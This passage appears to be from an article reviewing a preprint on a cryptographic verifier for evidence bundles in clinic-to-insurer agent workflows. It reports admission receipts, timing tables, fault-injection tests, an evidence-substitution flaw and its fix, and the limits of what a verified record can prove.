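The clinic might offer other evidence that the insurer got the claim, such as a success code from the insurer's web server. Alshammari and Bahsi don't accept this as a substitute. A server at the edge of the insurer's network can return the code before any system has looked at the claim. Saltzer, Reed and Clark discuss this long-standing networking problem in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*. They argue that functions placed in the lower levels of a system may be redundant or of little value, and give delivery acknowledgement as one example.

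In the prototype, a log entry does not prove that the receiver accepted the message. The design has the receiver's side validate a message before its hash goes into the log, so an entry would seem to imply that the receiver had the message and approved it. But in ten tests, the software added a message and a new checkpoint to the log and then refused the message because its evidence of an earlier step was faulty.

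The revised system therefore has a separate receiver admission receipt. The receiver uses its own key to sign a statement that it admitted a particular message, at a particular position in the log, under a named version of its admission policy. Because the receipt includes the position, if the clinic sends the same claim twice, the receipt for one entry can't be used for the other.

"Admitted" means the message passed the receiver's entry checks. It doesn't mean a person read the claim or the insurer's payment system processed it. Mih's exchange requires more of the receiver, which must sign an outcome and the result of each rule it applied. If the insurer withholds the receipt, the clinic's bundle will fail P₂ even when the claim arrived.

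### How long the checks take

For the main experiments, Alshammari and Bahsi generated 300 synthetic workflows with four messages each, which gave 1,200 valid bundles. They timed the verifier on a laptop. They ran the 300 insurance claims under a policy with four optional checks, then switched off one check at a time to see which were slow. The verifier accepted all 300 under every policy. The first version of the preprint lists these times.

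| Policy | Median time per claim | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| All four optional checks | 786 ms | – |
| Without the witness check | 746 ms | 5.1% |
| Without the continuity check | 762 ms | 3.0% |
| Without the delegation and earlier-result checks | 762 ms | 3.0% |
| Without the checkpoint journal | 183 ms | 76.7% |

The first row is the policy that Alshammari and Bahsi call "fully enabled", but even that policy has no receipt check, so none of these times include one.

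The exact figures call for some caution because a second experiment in the first version gave a median of 680 ms for the same kind of claim under the same policy, and nothing in the surviving records accounted for the difference. The revision therefore repeated the measurements with a corrected verifier and one shared set of bundles. Dropping the journal still saved the most time.

Checking the journal is slow because the verifier checks signatures throughout the file. In a separate test, the median time for one claim rose from 299 ms with 80 journal records to 853 ms with 1,200, or about half a millisecond per extra record. At that rate, a journal of 100,000 records would take about 50 seconds. An arbitrator with one disputed claim could easily wait that long, but an auditor with thousands of bundles would want an index. Message size hardly affected the time, with claims of 1 and 64 kibibytes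 taking 304 and 308 ms.

The type of message mattered more. In the first version, the referral, the scan order and the result each took about 400 ms. The claim took 680 ms because the verifier also had to check the result it relied on.

### Seventeen faults, and one that got through

To test whether the verifier rejects faulty evidence, Alshammari and Bahsi made 17 cases, each by changing one thing in or around a valid bundle. In one they altered the message after the sender had signed it. In others they replaced a hash in the inclusion proof, removed the witness's signature or attached a permission that belonged to a different message. The verifier rejected all 17, each at the expected check.

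This is good evidence that the checks work as programmed, but it isn't a detection rate, because the people who wrote the checks also chose the faults to exercise particular checks. None of the 17 faults involved a receipt. The revision describes some cases more modestly than the first version. The first version presented three cases as swapping the correct MRI result for a wrong one, but they only changed an unsigned label on the correct result.

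The revision then reports tests of a harder kind of fault, in which every piece of evidence is valid but belongs somewhere else. The verifier rejected 240 of the 250 swaps. It accepted the other ten, as planned, because the policy in those runs omitted the delegation check that would have caught them.

Another swap succeeded every time. Alshammari and Bahsi took a claim that referred to one MRI result and put a different valid result, for the same case and examination, where the verifier would look for the original. The verifier accepted all 50 of these bundles, and another 50 in a follow-up test. For example, a lab might issue a scan report and later correct it. A reviewer could then be shown the corrected report as the basis for a claim that relied on the first one, and the verifier would accept it.

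The original verifier checked that the result was genuine and concerned the right case, but not that it was the result the claim relied on. In the corrected version, the sender signs a reference that identifies the exact result by its hash, the key that signed it, its position in the log and the checkpoint. The new verifier rejected all 200 wrong results in the next test. It also rejects older claims that lack the reference.

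A smaller problem was that the verifier crashed on many damaged files. Given 400 claims or earlier results with broken syntax, wrong data types or missing fields, it rejected 120 and stopped with an unhandled error on the other 280. Stopping is safer than wrongly accepting a file, but it leaves the arbitrator without a verdict. After a repair, the verifier rejected all 400.

So the verifier had an important flaw despite its perfect score on the original 17 cases, and finding it took a different kind of test. The same two researchers also created the later tests and set most of the expected results in advance. They have not yet tested the verifier against an adaptive attacker or random combinations of faults.

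### Testing the admission receipts

Alshammari and Bahsi tested admission receipts separately, running each of the five policies with the receipt either optional or required. The verifier accepted the correct bundles in all 400 checks. They then ran 1,600 checks with 16 kinds of fault, such as a missing receipt, an invalid signature, or a receipt issued for another message or another version of the receiver's policy. The verifier rejected 1,500 and accepted the 100 in which the receipt was missing but optional.

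When the receipt is optional, the verifier still checks any receipt it finds, so a party with a faulty receipt can do better by deleting it. A reviewer who cares whether the message was admitted must require the receipt.

A further test came close to the example of the clinic and the insurer. Alshammari and Bahsi generated ten new workflows with admission receipts and ten without:

- The 40 messages with receipts passed under all five policies when the receipt was required (200 acceptances).
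- The 40 messages without receipts passed under all five when it was optional (200 acceptances).
- The ten insurance claims without receipts failed under all five when it was required (50 rejections).

They also made the software refuse 60 messages, for reasons such as an invalid sender or a missing permission. None of the refusals produced a receipt, even for the ten messages that had already reached the log. In this prototype, then, a receipt, unlike a log entry, reliably showed that a message had been admitted.

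Each workflow in this test had a single receiving gateway. In a real hospital network, the consultant, the lab and the insurer would run separate systems with their own keys and admission policies. The test provides little evidence of how well these systems would work together.

### Keys, witnesses and real records

The verifier treats the supplied list of public keys as correct, and for receipts it also relies on the reviewer knowing which key the insurer had authorised to sign them. If the clinic could get its own key onto the list under the insurer's name, it could forge a receipt that passed every check.

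The experiments show that the software can verify a second signature, but they don't show that a witness would catch a dishonest log operator, because the same administrators run the prototype's log and its witness.

The bundles are also much tidier than real records would be. All 300 workflows in the main experiments have the same four steps and differ mainly in their identifiers, times and signatures. None includes a lost file, a key replaced halfway through or two results accidentally sent in the wrong order. Synthetic data can't show how often hospitals and insurers would preserve a complete bundle, which is perhaps the most important practical question. If nobody preserved a bundle, the verifier has nothing to check, and Alshammari and Bahsi don't treat a missing bundle as proof that the event never happened.

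### Accepted, but wrong or never carried out

The clinic's bundle could pass every check, including the one for the receipt, even if the scan never took place. The verifier confirms that the lab's key signed a result, that the claim refers to that result and that the agent had permission to submit claims. It does this by comparing hashes, signatures and identifiers, which can't show whether a patient was ever in the scanner. It also doesn't examine the agent's reasoning, so a claim with the wrong billing code could pass if the agent signed it properly and had permission to submit claims.

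*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026), which proposes a general method for checking agents' work, similarly distinguishes requirements about a record from requirements about the world. The record alone can't show whether a requirement about the world was met. By that rule, neither accepting nor rejecting the clinic's bundle proves whether the scan took place.

Acceptance also doesn't show what the insurer did with the claim afterwards. The insurer may have accepted the claim on Monday and refused it on Tuesday, or its payment system may have lost it. The clinic would need a bank statement to prove payment, and a signed decision from the insurer to prove a refusal.

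In the bearings dispute, an admission receipt from company B would settle more than this. It would refer to the hash of A's order, so if A or B had kept the order itself, the arbitrator could see whether B had admitted an order for 100 bearings or for 1,000. The arbitrator would still have to ask the carrier how many B shipped.
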